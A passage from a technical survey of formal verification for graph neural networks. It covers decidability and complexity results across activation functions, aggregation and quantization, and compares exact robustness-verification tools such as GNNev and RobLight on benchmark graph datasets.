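Let N(x) be the formula equivalent to the network. Sufficiency holds exactly when S ∧ ¬N is unsatisfiable, necessity when N ∧ ¬S is unsatisfiable, and consistency when N ∧ S is satisfiable. Two networks with formulas N₁ and N₂ are equivalent when N₁ ∧ ¬N₂ and N₂ ∧ ¬N₁ are both unsatisfiable.

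Suppose a one-layer network accepts x when g − 2r ≥ 1, where g and r are the numbers of green and red out-neighbours of x, and the specification is "x has more green out-neighbours than red ones", or g − r ≥ 1. An accepted node that violated the specification would satisfy g − 2r ≥ 1 and g − r ≤ 0, so 2r + 1 ≤ g ≤ r, which is impossible for natural numbers. The specification is therefore necessary for acceptance. It is not sufficient, because g = 2, r = 1 satisfies both g − r ≥ 1 and g − 2r ≤ 0. Node a in the earlier five-node graph has these neighbour counts, and the network rejects it.

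This example needs only arithmetic because the network has a single layer. With more layers, the neighbours must meet conditions of their own, and so must their neighbours. If the network and the specification are local, the combined formula belongs to GP², whose finite satisfiability problem is decidable. GP² also contains the sentence ∀x N(x), which is satisfiable exactly when the network is universally satisfiable. Benedikt and colleagues conclude that both their problems are decidable for local networks with eventually constant activations. They give no complexity bound for universal satisfiability.

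### What an answer means for a trained network

If S ∧ ¬N is unsatisfiable, the network accepts every node that satisfies S in every finite graph, including graphs larger than any in the training data. Testing cannot establish this. But the result is only as informative as the specification. A network that accepts every node passes every sufficiency check, and one that accepts no node passes every necessity check. Checking whether N alone is satisfiable is useful partly because it detects networks that accept no node.

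If S ∧ ¬N is satisfiable, a counterexample exists, but it may be a graph that never occurs in practice, such as a molecule in which one atom has a thousand bonds. The user can rule out such graphs by adding conditions to S, for example that x and all nodes within a few steps of it have at most four neighbours. This works only for conditions that the logic can express. A local formula cannot, for example, require an atom to lie on a ring of six atoms. A single counterexample does not show how often the network errs on realistic inputs.

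### Local networks: searching a tree branch by branch

The formula N(x) can be exponentially longer than the description of the network. For local networks with truncated ReLU, Benedikt and colleagues search directly for an accepted input instead of writing the formula down. They prove that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete.

The proof starts from the fact that such a network can produce only finitely many values. There may be exponentially many, but each can be written with polynomially many digits. The same is true of a node's history, which consists of its initial vector and its vector after each layer so far. The algorithm works with histories because each layer uses the neighbours' vectors from the previous layer.

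The next step shows that it is enough to search for trees. Suppose a network with L layers accepts a node v. The unravelling of the graph at v is a tree whose nodes are the paths of at most L edges that start at v. A path may follow edges forwards or backwards, but may not immediately return along the edge it just used. Each path takes the colours of its last node, and its parent is that path without its last edge.

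For example, take the cycle a → b → c → a and a network with two layers. Unravelling the cycle at a gives the tree

b → c → a → b → c,

with the root a in the middle. The c at the right-hand end lacks the edge to a that it has in the cycle, so its vector may be wrong after one layer. The error could reach its neighbour b in the second layer and the root in a third, but the network has only two. It therefore gives the root the same result as the original node. A readout would spoil this argument, because the tree and the cycle have different numbers of nodes.

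A node of the tree may still have very many children. We can group them by their history and the direction of the edge, and use one unknown for the size of each group. Each entry in the parent's own history then gives a linear constraint. If the entry is 2/3, the weighted sum inside the activation function must equal 2/3. If it is 1, the sum must be at least 1, and if it is 0, at most 0. There can be exponentially many unknowns, but the number of constraints is at most the total number of vector entries across all layers. By the theorem on sparse solutions and Papadimitriou's bound, polynomially many groups are therefore enough, and the size of each group has only polynomially many digits. Working from the bottom of the tree upwards, we can replace each node's children with the right numbers of copies of existing subtrees.

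For instance, a layer that computes TrReLU(g − 999,999) can force a node to have a million green neighbours. These neighbours can all have the same history, so one history and a 20-bit number are enough to describe them.

The algorithm guesses a history for the root whose final value is at least 1/2. It then guesses the root's colours and the groups of its children, computes the resulting history, and compares it with the guess. It checks each group in the same way, one level further down, including the parent among the neighbours, and reuses the memory for the next group. It stores only one branch at a time, with at most L levels, so it needs only polynomial memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, because by Savitch's theorem any problem that a nondeterministic algorithm solves in polynomial memory is in PSPACE.

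To prove PSPACE-hardness, Benedikt and colleagues translate the description logic ALC into networks in polynomial time. Satisfiability for ALC is PSPACE-hard even with a single relation, and the translation counts only outgoing edges.

With a fixed number of layers, the problem is NP-complete. If every node has at most k groups of children, the algorithm makes at most 1 + k + k² + … + k^L checks, which is a polynomial number for fixed L. NP-hardness requires only two layers and a graph with a single node. The node's colours serve as the truth values of a propositional formula with m clauses of three literals each. For the clause p ∨ ¬q ∨ r, the first layer computes

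TrReLU(p + (1 − q) + r),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds up these values and computes TrReLU(sum − m + 1), which is 1 only if all m clauses are true.

### The logic K#

Pierre Nunn, Marco Sälzer, François Schwarzentruber and Nicolas Troquard independently proved a very similar result in 2024, for truncated ReLU and integer weights. Their modal logic, K#, has linear inequalities built from two kinds of term. The term #φ is the number of successors that satisfy φ, and 1_φ is 1 if φ is true at the current node and 0 otherwise.

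The term 1_φ fits the way a layer uses a node's own vector. Suppose a layer computes TrReLU(3·Red(x) + g − 2r − 1). Its output is 1 exactly when

3·1_Red + #Green − 2·#Red ≥ 2.

MP² has no such term, so its formula needs two cases: g − 2r ≥ −1 if x is red, and g − 2r ≥ 2 if it is not. With ten colours in the sum, there could be 1,024 cases. Schwarzentruber notes that the two kinds of logic can express the same properties, but probably not with formulas of similar length.

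The translation from networks with integer weights to K# is efficient only if each subformula is stored once, however often it occurs. Schwarzentruber teaches a satisfiability procedure that combines the usual search for modal logic with BAPA, which handles the numbers of successors. For rational weights with common denominator M, his translation multiplies all values after layer t by M^t to make them whole numbers. It then needs a term for each possible value, so the formula can again be exponentially long.

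### Limited precision

Computers store weights and vectors with a limited number of bits, so a theorem about exact arithmetic may fail for the program a user runs. For example, with saturating 4-bit numbers from −8 to 7, a result above 7 becomes 7 and one below −8 becomes −8. The network that computes TrReLU(g − 2r) with exact numbers accepts a node with 20 green and 8 red out-neighbours, because 20 − 16 = 4. With the 4-bit numbers, both counts become 7 and −2·7 becomes −8, so the sum is −1 and the network rejects the node.

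Quantized GNNs have this finite arithmetic built into their definition. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard proved in 2025 that verifying them is PSPACE-complete if they have no readout. At the KR 2026 conference, Chernobrovkin and colleagues showed that with a readout, satisfiability and consistency are NEXP-complete, while sufficiency and necessity are complete for coNEXP, the class of problems whose complements are in NEXP. The upper bounds hold for any activation function computable in time exponential in the number of bits.

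Readout has little effect on how much computation it takes to run a network on one given graph. As Chernobrovkin and colleagues point out, a local network can simulate readout with an extra relation that joins every pair of nodes. But a verification procedure searches through all graphs, and it must ensure that this relation joins every pair. The table below shows how this affects satisfiability.

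| The network sums over | Exact numbers, truncated ReLU | Quantized numbers |
|---|---|---|
| out-neighbours | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| out-neighbours and all nodes | NEXP-complete for integer weights, decidable for rational weights | NEXP-complete |
| out-neighbours, in-neighbours and all nodes | undecidable | decidable |

The undecidable case follows from the reduction of Hilbert's tenth problem to MP². Universal satisfiability is also undecidable, because a solution of the equations yields a graph in which the formula is true at every node. For exact networks that keep the readout in its own layers, Benedikt and colleagues proved in October 2026 that satisfiability is decidable.

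Excluding in-neighbours also avoids undecidability, even with exact numbers, as the middle row shows. Benedikt and colleagues had listed this case as open. Chernobrovkin and colleagues proved it decidable for integer weights by a translation into ALCSCC⁺⁺, the description logic that mixes local and global counts of outgoing edges. For rational weights, decidability follows via MP² with counts of outgoing edges only. Their theorem for quantized networks also concerns sums over out-neighbours and all nodes.

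### Why finite precision restores decidability

Suppose a node has c neighbours with the same value k. Because only finitely many numbers are available, repeatedly adding k eventually either leaves the sum unchanged, as with saturating numbers, or makes it cycle, as with numbers that wrap around after an overflow. The sum therefore depends on the exact value of c only up to some threshold, and beyond that only on the remainder of c modulo a fixed number. The same holds for a count over the whole graph.

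Two-variable logic with ultimately periodic counting can express such conditions for neighbours in both directions and for all nodes, and its finite satisfiability problem is decidable. For saturating numbers, even C² is enough. The encoding of multiplication fails because it must compare the number of edges at a node with the size of a set, however large both are. With 4-bit saturating numbers, for example, 8 edges and a set of 20 elements both count as 7.

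This argument assumes, as Chernobrovkin and colleagues do, that the network always adds the neighbours' values in the same order. The result of saturating addition depends on the order. In 4-bit arithmetic, for example, (7 + 1) − 1 is 6, but 7 + (1 − 1) is 7. A real program may add the values in whatever order the graph's data are stored.

For the NEXP bound, Chernobrovkin and colleagues adapt the proof for ALCSCC⁺⁺. The type of a node now records the value of every expression that the network computes at that node, including the sums. With n-bit numbers and a description of length s, there are at most 2^(ns) types. The exponentially long BAPA formula also requires the sums to be correct. It uses a quantized version of BAPA, in which the size of a set is the n-bit result of adding 1 once per element. An algorithm can guess this result k for each set B, then use the ordinary constraint |B|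 = k if k is below the limit, or |B| ≥ k if k is at the limit. Quantized BAPA is therefore in NP, like the original, and the rest of the proof carries over.

### Exponentially large grids

The lower bound comes from a tiling problem that is NEXP-hard. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each side. The input is a number n, some types of tile, and the tiles at the start of the bottom row. The question is whether tiles of these types can cover a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid so that touching sides have the same colour. The grid is a torus, so its top edge joins its bottom edge and its left edge joins its right edge.

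Chernobrovkin and colleagues describe the grid with a formula of polynomial length. Each position is a node, and 2n binary features give its coordinates. Because there is only one edge relation, the formula uses intermediate nodes to distinguish directions. Every position has one edge to a "north" node and one to an "east" node, and each of these has a single edge to the next position in that direction. Local conditions ensure that each step increases the corresponding coordinate by one and that the colours of neighbouring tiles match.

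These conditions do not yet guarantee a grid. Going north then east from (0,0) and going east then north both lead to nodes with coordinates (1,1), but these may be different nodes with different tiles. Local counts alone could not prevent this, since unravelling would separate the two routes. The formula therefore uses a global count to require at most 4ⁿ positions. Paths from (0,0) lead to every pair of coordinates, so there are also at least 4ⁿ positions. Each pair then occurs exactly once, and both routes end at the same node.

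For n = 10, the formula describes a graph with more than three million nodes, including the intermediate ones. But the construction needs numbers with at least 2n bits. With 8-bit numbers, it works only up to n = 4, a grid of 16 × 16 positions, so it does not show that verification is this hard for networks with precision fixed at 8 bits.

### Accuracy and a first implementation

Chernobrovkin and colleagues also tested how much accuracy networks with readout lose through quantization. They trained 9,000 networks on random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, varying the activation function, depth, width and learning rate. The labels came from C² properties such as "between 8 and 10 blue nodes are not neighbours of x". They trained another 80 networks on protein interaction data. Converting the weights to 8-bit integers generally changed the accuracy by no more than 1%. On the protein data, accuracy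 changed little down to 6 bits and dropped markedly at 5 bits and below. The software kept the vectors as floating-point numbers between operations, so these networks only approximate the ones in the theorems.

Verification is easier when restricted to graphs with at most K nodes, with K given in unary. An algorithm can then guess a graph and run the network on it, so consistency is NP-complete, while sufficiency and necessity are coNP-complete. If a search finds no counterexample, one with more than K nodes may still exist.

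Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype for this restricted problem. It translates a trained network into a C program and passes it to ESBMC, which checks such programs by turning them into logical constraints for a solver. The solver can handle piecewise linear activations such as ReLU and truncated ReLU exactly, but not functions like the sigmoid that involve exponentials. To keep the constraints manageable, the team limited the vectors inside the network to between 2 and 5 entries. Even so, the running time increased dramatically when the graphs had two nodes instead of one. Each additional node adds unknowns for its features, sums and outputs, and every ReLU adds a case distinction.

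## 2023 to 2026: unbounded activations

The standard activation function in practice is ReLU, max(0, z), which has no upper limit. A ReLU network can do everything that a network with truncated ReLU can do, because

TrReLU(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

For z = 5 this gives 5 − 4 = 1. One layer computes the two terms and the next subtracts them, so the simulation doubles the number of layers. According to *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025), the simulation also works for networks that take the mean or the maximum of the neighbours' vectors instead of the sum. Every problem that is undecidable for truncated ReLU is therefore undecidable for ReLU.

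The decidability proofs rely on a finite list of possible values, so they do not carry over to unbounded activations. A single ReLU layer can output a node's number of out-neighbours, which can be any natural number.

### Sums of counts

Suppose a node x has m out-neighbours, each of which has n out-neighbours. The first layer of a ReLU network can compute n at each neighbour, and the second can add these values to get m·n at x. With truncated ReLU, each neighbour could pass on at most 1.

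The second layer can count the two-edge paths that start at x. Benedikt, Lu and Tan showed in 2024 that this lets local ReLU networks express more than local networks with eventually constant activations. Their example is the property "x has as many two-edge paths to green nodes as to blue ones". Suppose x has edges to p and q, p has edges to n green nodes, and q has edges to m blue ones. A ReLU network can compare n with m at x. In a network with truncated ReLU, the vectors at p and q stop changing once n and m are large enough, so the network can no longer distinguish n = m from n = m + 1.

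Benedikt, Lu and Tan translate every formula of a logic that counts two-edge paths into a ReLU network, but they leave open which logic matches ReLU networks exactly. Grohe (2023) shows in *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* that a guarded first-order logic with counting can define every property computed by a single network with rational weights and piecewise linear activations (finitely many straight pieces, as in ReLU). But satisfiability for that logic is undecidable, so translating a network into it does not provide a way to verify the network.

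### Multiplication around a single node

Benedikt, Lu and Tan determined when satisfiability is decidable for ReLU networks on coloured graphs:

- for local networks that sum over both in-neighbours and out-neighbours, it is undecidable;
- for networks that sum over out-neighbours and use a readout, it is undecidable;
- for local networks that sum only over out-neighbours, it is NEXP-complete.

The proof of the first result again starts from Hilbert's tenth problem. Each unknown has a colour, and its value is the number of out-neighbours of a root node that have that colour. A node may have several colours. The root can compute all these counts in one layer, so it can check equations of the forms u = 1 and u = v + w directly.

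An equation u = v·w needs an extra colour P. In slightly simplified form, the proof requires that

- every out-neighbour of the root has no in-neighbour except the root,
- every out-neighbour of the root with colour W has edges to exactly v nodes of colour P, and the root's other out-neighbours have none, and
- the edges from the root's out-neighbours to nodes of colour P number u in total.

There are w out-neighbours with colour W, so the second condition gives v·w edges, and the third then forces u = v·w.

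For 2·3 = 6, let the root have six out-neighbours, c₁ to c₆. All six have colour U, the first two also have colour V, and the first three also have colour W. Each of c₁, c₂ and c₃ has edges to two nodes of colour P. The network checks the conditions in four steps.

1. Every node counts the colours among its out-neighbours. The root obtains v = 2, w = 3 and u = 6, while c₁, c₂ and c₃ each count two nodes of colour P.
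2. Every node adds up the values of v at its in-neighbours. The root is the only in-neighbour of each cᵢ, so each cᵢ receives the number 2.
3. Each cᵢ with colour W compares this number with its own count of P, and each of the others checks that its count of P is 0. All six also check that they have only one in-neighbour.
4. The root adds up the counts of P at its out-neighbours, 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6, and compares the sum with u. It also checks that all its out-neighbours passed the tests in step 3.

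ReLU can test whether two whole numbers p and q are equal, because ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(q − p)) is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise.

The nodes of colour P are needed because ReLU layers cannot switch an arbitrarily large number on or off. Without these nodes, each cᵢ with colour W would have to send the number 2 back to the root while the others send 0. Adding the colour W to a node changes one input from 0 to 1, which changes the output of fixed ReLU layers by at most a fixed amount, but here the output would have to change by v. The graph therefore has to supply the right number of edges, and the network only checks it.

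The full network always has 16 layers, and adding equations only makes its vectors longer. Limiting the number of layers therefore does not make the problem decidable, whereas with truncated ReLU the same limit lowers the complexity to NP. Satisfiability is also undecidable on undirected graphs.

### Readout without incoming edges

For networks that combine a readout with sums over out-neighbours, satisfiability is decidable with truncated ReLU but undecidable with ReLU, because a readout can then give every node an arbitrarily large number. For example, in a graph with five nodes, three of them green, a first readout counts the green nodes and gives every node the value 3. A second readout adds up these values and gets 3·5 = 15.

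The encoding of equations now represents the value of an unknown as the number of nodes of its colour in the whole graph. Every node of colour W gets v from the readout and checks that it has edges to v nodes of colour P. A second readout adds up these counts, which gives v·w. No node needs information from its in-neighbours.

Benedikt and colleagues showed that satisfiability is decidable for networks with truncated ReLU when local sums and readouts are in separate layers. The same restriction does not make it decidable for ReLU. The encoding used to prove undecidability never needs a local sum and a readout in the same vector entry, so the two can be moved into separate layers without changing what the network accepts.

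### Why outgoing edges alone are decidable

A local network that uses only outgoing edges can still compute *a*·*b* at a node with *a* neighbours of degree *b*. But it cannot ensure that all the neighbours have the same degree, because they receive no information from the node they share. The second layer therefore adds *a* numbers that can differ, and the result need not be a product.

The decision procedure describes all possible histories of a node (its vectors layer by layer). Adding a new node with edges to any nodes in any graphs does not change those nodes' vectors. The possible histories after ℓ layers are therefore those obtained by choosing colours for the new node and any finite collection of histories with ℓ − 1 layers for its out-neighbours, adding up these histories, and applying the formulas of the layers.

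The sums of all finite collections form a Kleene star, as in the proof for GP². Suppose that the first layer computes ReLU(2g − 1), where g is the number of green out-neighbours. Its possible values are 0 and the odd numbers. If the vector also has an entry that is always 1, a node in the second layer receives a pair (k, s), where k is its number of out-neighbours and s is the sum of their values. The possible pairs are the finite sums of

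(1,0), (1,1), (1,3), (1,5) and so on.

The pair (1,4) is impossible because 4 is not odd, but (2,4) is possible because 4 = 1 + 3. Every s is possible when k is at least 2. The set of possible pairs is infinite but semilinear.

In general, an existential Presburger formula with Kleene stars describes all possible histories. Its size is polynomial in the size of the network, and its stars are nested one level deeper for each layer. Christoph Haase and Georg Zetzsche proved in 2019 that satisfiability for such formulas is NEXP-complete, and NP-complete if the nesting depth is fixed. Satisfiability for the networks is therefore in NEXP, and in NP if the number of layers is fixed. The proof covers all piecewise linear activations with rational coefficients.

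Neither bound can be improved. Benedikt, Lu and Tan prove NEXP-hardness by translating formulas with nested stars back into ReLU networks, using one round of sums over out-neighbours for each star. Unbounded values thus raise the complexity from PSPACE-complete to NEXP-complete for these networks. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that verifying quantized local networks remains PSPACE-complete with ReLU.

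### Accepting every node

Universal satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the network accepts every node of some graph. It is undecidable in both cases where satisfiability is undecidable. With a readout, the same proof works because the network gives the same answer at every node of a graph.

Local networks need a different proof, because the earlier one guarantees acceptance only at the root. Benedikt, Lu and Tan encode the run of a two-counter machine, a program that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, or test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm decides whether such a machine halts. In the encoding, each step is a node with an edge to the next step's node. The number of C₁-coloured nodes it has edges to is the value of the first counter, and the number of C₂-coloured nodes is the value of the second.

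If an instruction adds 1 to the first counter, the network checks at the corresponding step x that

(two-edge paths from x to nodes of colour C₁) − (edges from x to nodes of colour C₁) = 1.

For instance, if the counter goes from 3 to 4, there are four such paths through the next step and three direct edges. Every step must also have exactly one incoming edge from the step before it (or from a start node). The run therefore cannot return to an earlier step, so in a finite graph it must end with the machine halting. The proof counts incoming edges, so it does not apply to local networks that use only outgoing ones.

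### Numbers as node labels

So far, the input graphs have had coloured nodes, which allow only finitely many labels. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) allowed any vector of real numbers as a label. They studied output reachability for ReLU networks on undirected graphs. Given a description of the permitted inputs and a description of certain outputs, the problem is to decide whether any permitted input leads to such an output. Satisfiability is the special case in which every coloured graph is permitted and the output must be at least 1/2.

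They proved output reachability undecidable for networks that classify whole graphs. Such a network adds up the final vectors of all nodes and computes its answer from the total, a step called the readout. The problem is undecidable even if every labelled graph is permitted and the question is only whether the output can be exactly 0. It is already undecidable for networks with one round of sums over neighbours before the readout.

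The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The input is a list of pairs of words, and the task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, so that the first words and the second words spell the same text. For the pairs (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, since

aab·ba·aab·b = aa·bb·aa·abb = aabbaaabb.

A graph represents a solution as two chains of nodes, with one node per letter and edges that mark where each pair begins. Linear conditions on the labels of a node and its neighbours check that the chains match. The network adds a positive number for each violated condition, so the total is 0 only if the graph violates none.

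For networks that classify single nodes, Sälzer and Lange proved output reachability decidable if the input description limits the number of neighbours and otherwise sets only linear conditions on labels near the classified node. As with coloured graphs, it is enough to consider trees as deep as the network has layers, or deeper if the conditions reach further. Because the number of neighbours is limited, these trees have finitely many shapes. With at most three neighbours per node and two layers, for example, a tree has at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. For each shape, the GNN becomes an ordinary neural network whose inputs are the labels, and output reachability is decidable for ordinary ReLU networks.

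The problem becomes undecidable for these networks too if the input description can require a node with edges to all the others. A local sum at that node covers the rest of the graph, so the description provides a readout that the network lacks.

### A tape in a single number

Limiting the degree makes the problem decidable, but it is still hard. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) proves that with rational labels, satisfiability on graphs of bounded degree is NEXP-complete if the bound is written in unary. It is NEXP-hard even for degree 3, with ReLU or truncated ReLU. With colours as labels, the same problem is in PSPACE. Sälzer credits the idea of the proof to the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

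A rational label is powerful because its digits can store the tape of a Turing machine. With two tape symbols, 1 and 2, the proof writes the tape as a fraction in base 4, where 1 also serves as the blank symbol that fills the rest of the tape. The tape 2, 1, 1, 1, … becomes

2/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 7/12.

Computing 4x − a removes the first symbol a from a tape with code x. For example, removing the 2 from 7/12 gives 4·7/12 − 2 = 1/3, the code of an empty tape. All codes lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so a wrong guess of the first symbol can be detected because the result falls outside this range. Guessing 1 instead of 2 here gives 4·7/12 − 1 = 4/3, which is too large.

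Each step of the machine therefore becomes a set of linear conditions, but a run can have exponentially many steps. The proof arranges the run as a binary tree. The root stores the first and last configurations of the whole run, its two children store those of the first and second halves, and so on down to single steps. A run of 1,024 steps needs only ten levels below the root, and no node has more than three neighbours. Every node checks its own conditions, and further layers add up the errors towards the root, which accepts if the total is 0.

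### Maximum, mean and monotonic networks

If a local network takes the maximum over neighbours instead of the sum, its values stay bounded even with ReLU. Cuenca Grau and colleagues found that such networks match the modal logic K, so their satisfiability problem is decidable.

The mean of zeros and ones can be any fraction from 0 to 1, so a network with mean aggregation can produce infinitely many values. Mean aggregation suits conditions on ratios, such as "at least half of x's successors are green". *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* compares a modal logic of ratios with graded modal logic, which can express "at least two successors are green". Neither logic can express everything the other can. But on graphs with at most n nodes, graded modal logic can express every ratio condition by listing the possible numbers of successors.

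Another way to keep ReLU networks decidable is to require them to be monotonic, meaning that adding colours or edges never turns acceptance into rejection. Sälzer cites a 2023 result by David Tena Cucala and colleagues that monotonic networks using maximum and sum can be translated into rules of the database language Datalog, which makes satisfiability decidable. The network that computes ReLU(g − 2r) from the numbers of green and red neighbours is not monotonic, because adding a red neighbour can turn acceptance into rejection.

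## 2025 and 2026: checking trained networks with solvers

Trained GNNs usually combine ReLU with numerical features, and for many such networks, questions about all graphs are undecidable. Existing tools for trained networks answer the narrower question of adversarial robustness, which is whether a small change to a given graph can alter the class that the network assigns to a given node.

The user specifies which changes count as small. A set F of fragile edges lists where an attacker may add or delete an edge. A global budget limits the total number of edge changes, and a local budget limits the number at each node. The user also gives a range for each feature value. The network is robust at the node if no permitted change alters the node's class.

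This question is always decidable. The edges of a fixed graph can be changed in only finitely many ways, so an algorithm can run the network on each resulting graph. If features may vary, there are infinitely many inputs. But for a network with sums and ReLU, fixing the edges and choosing which ReLUs output zero leaves only a system of linear inequalities to solve. The question remains decidable if the network has a readout, because the number of nodes is known.

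Robustness is hard to verify because there are so many cases. If an attacker can delete up to 10 of the 100 edges that can influence a node, there are more than 19 trillion graphs to check. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, prove that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, even for one fixed network with two layers of sums. They reduce from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target.

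For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, a node has four neighbours with the features 3, 5, 6 and −8, and the attacker may delete up to three of the four edges. The network sums the features of the remaining neighbours, computes the absolute value of this sum s as ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), and changes the class if the result is below 1/2. Deleting the edge from the 6 leaves 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, so the attack succeeds. At least one edge must remain, so the sum can be zero only if the −8 stays and the remaining positive numbers add up to 8.

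### An example with one deletable edge

Suppose a node v has three neighbours with the values 2, 1 and 3, and the attacker may delete only the edge from the third, so that edge is fragile and the other two are fixed. The network computes the sum s of the neighbours' values. The fixed edges contribute 3, and the fragile edge contributes either 3 or 0, so s lies in the interval [3, 6]. In general, the lower end is the sum of the fixed contributions and the negative fragile ones, and the upper end is the sum of the fixed contributions and the positive fragile ones.

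Let s be the score of class A. Then v belongs to A if s is higher than the score of class B. The table shows three possible scores for B.

| Score of B | Interval for B | Edge kept | Edge deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [2, 2] | 6 > 2 | 3 > 2 | robust, and the intervals prove it |
| s − 1 | [2, 5] | 6 > 5 | 3 > 2 | robust, but the intervals overlap |
| 4 | [4, 4] | 6 > 4 | 3 < 4 | deleting the edge changes the class |

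Computing intervals layer by layer takes little time and covers all possible attacks at once. But the intervals don't capture the connection between the two scores in the second row, so they can overlap even when no attack exists. An exact tool needs another method when the intervals overlap.

### Translating the network into constraints

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a tool that handles these cases. It translates the network and the permitted changes into a mixed-integer program, a system of constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver, then searches for a solution.

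In the example, an unknown p is 1 if the attacker deletes the edge and 0 otherwise, and an unknown m is the third neighbour's contribution:

p = 1 → m = 0,
p = 0 → m = 3,
s = 2 + 1 + m.

For an edge that the attacker may add, the two cases are reversed. The budget limits the sum of the unknowns p, and each ReLU becomes a constraint h = max(y, 0). The last constraint requires some other class to score at least as high as the original one. If the system has no solution, the network is robust at this node. Otherwise, the solution describes an attack, where a tied score also counts as an attack.

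GNNev was the first exact tool to cover the maximum and the mean as well as the sum. The mean is awkward because the number of neighbours depends on the attack, so the constraint "number of neighbours × mean = sum" multiplies two unknowns.

Narrow intervals for the unknowns help the solver, and the budget can narrow them further. Liu and colleagues give an example with a budget of one change. A node has one fixed neighbour with a value in [0, 1] and two deletable ones with values in [2, 3] and [3, 5]. The attacker may also add an edge from a node with a value in [−3, 4] or from one with a value in [−2, 2]. Without the budget, the mean could range from −1.67 to 3.33. With the budget, the minimum rises to 0.5, because the single change that can lower the mean most is adding the neighbour with value −3, and (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5. The maximum falls only to 3.25.

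Even the narrower intervals widen quickly from layer to layer. For a network that uses sums on a dataset of Yelp reviews, their average width grew from 1.8 after the first layer to 712 after the third. Without the budget, the average width grew from 11 to 7,880.

GNNev also gives the solver the network's constraints one layer at a time, starting with the last layer. It first lets the values from the layer before vary freely within their intervals. If this looser system has no solution, the network is robust and the tool can stop. Otherwise, it adds the constraints for the previous layer and tries again. Stopping early saves work because each earlier layer adds nodes one step further from the node in question.

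### What the constraint solver could handle

Liu and colleagues tested networks with three layers and hidden vectors of 32 entries, and limited each check to 300 seconds. They compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN, an exact tool that Christopher Hojny and colleagues published in 2024. The comparison covered only sums and edge deletions, with only one rival class.

On Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers and their citations, both tools solved every case with a budget of two deletions. GNNev averaged 5 seconds and SCIP-MPNN averaged 14 seconds. On CiteSeer, a similar graph, the difference was small. GNNev solved slightly fewer cases there than SCIP-MPNN with a budget of 50.

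Verifying classifiers of whole graphs is harder than verifying node classifiers because the output depends on every node. The ENZYMES dataset has 600 protein graphs with 33 nodes on average. GNNev solved all 600 when at most one deletion was allowed. With up to five deletions, it solved 152 and SCIP-MPNN solved 35.

The tool also found weaknesses in accurate networks. On a dataset for detecting fraud among Amazon users, the network with mean aggregation classified 97.6% of the test nodes correctly. But changing only the length of a username, within the range 1 to 10, could change its answer for 29.1% of the nodes checked. The nodes checked came from a sample of 1,000 correctly classified nodes with at most 200 nodes in their three-step neighbourhood, so the figure may differ for better-connected users.

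For MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, some of the successful attacks produced graphs that are not valid molecules. Such attacks reveal something about the network but may never occur in practice. In the tests on single nodes, F contained only one randomly chosen new edge per node, so for added edges, "robust" means robust against only those few additions.

### Replacing the solver with a search

Lu and colleagues dispense with the general-purpose solver. Their tool, RobLight, searches through the possible attacks and uses a fast test to cut the search short. At each point of the search, some fragile edges are still undecided. The test has two parts:

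- It runs the network on the graph in which every undecided edge is as in the original. If the class differs from the original one, this graph is an attack.
- It computes intervals for the scores over all ways to decide the remaining edges. If the lowest possible score of the original class is at least the highest possible score of every other class, no attack exists in this part of the search.

If neither part gives an answer, RobLight picks an undecided edge and tries both keeping it as it was and changing it. Changing it uses one unit of the budget. In the second row of the table, the intervals overlap, so the search splits on the only fragile edge. Each branch then contains a single graph with exact scores, 6 against 5 in one and 3 against 2 in the other, so the result is "robust".

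The method is sound because both parts of the test give an answer only when it is guaranteed to be correct. It is also complete because every split decides one more edge, and the test always gives an answer once no undecided edges remain. In the worst case, the method runs 2^(k+1) − 1 tests for k fragile edges.

Several improvements keep the search far below this worst case. RobLight first decides the edges closest to the node in question, as these usually affect the result most. After each decision it recomputes only the values that could have changed. For sums and means, it also multiplies each neighbour's vector by the weights before adding. Suppose a neighbour whose edge is undecided has the vector (1, 1) and the weights are 1 and −1. Adding first gives each entry the interval [0, 1], so the computed range for their difference is [−1, 1]. Multiplying first gives 1 − 1 = 0, which shows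 that the neighbour has no effect.

On Cora with sums, these improvements together cut the average time from 5.1 seconds to 0.002 seconds on the cases that every version of the tool could solve. The number of tests was about 2^(0.29·(k+1)), which is still exponential in k. At this rate, a node with 30 fragile edges needs about 500 tests instead of up to two billion. Narrowing the intervals with the budget did not make RobLight noticeably faster, probably because it hardly reduced the number of tests.

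The main comparison used networks with four layers and a hidden width of 32. It allowed only edge deletions, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. The table gives the number of cases each tool solved within 300 seconds and its average time on those cases.

| Dataset and aggregation | Cases | RobLight | GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 10,832 | 10,826 (0.22 s) | 8,122 (23 s) |
| Cora, maximum | 10,832 | 10,813 (0.36 s) | 7,092 (94 s) |
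| Cora, mean | 10,832 | 10,832 (0.11 s) | 7,473 (24 s) |
| CiteSeer, sum | 13,248 | 13,228 (0.13 s) | 12,367 (15 s) |
| CiteSeer, maximum | 13,248 | 13,206 (0.26 s) | 11,020 (71 s) |
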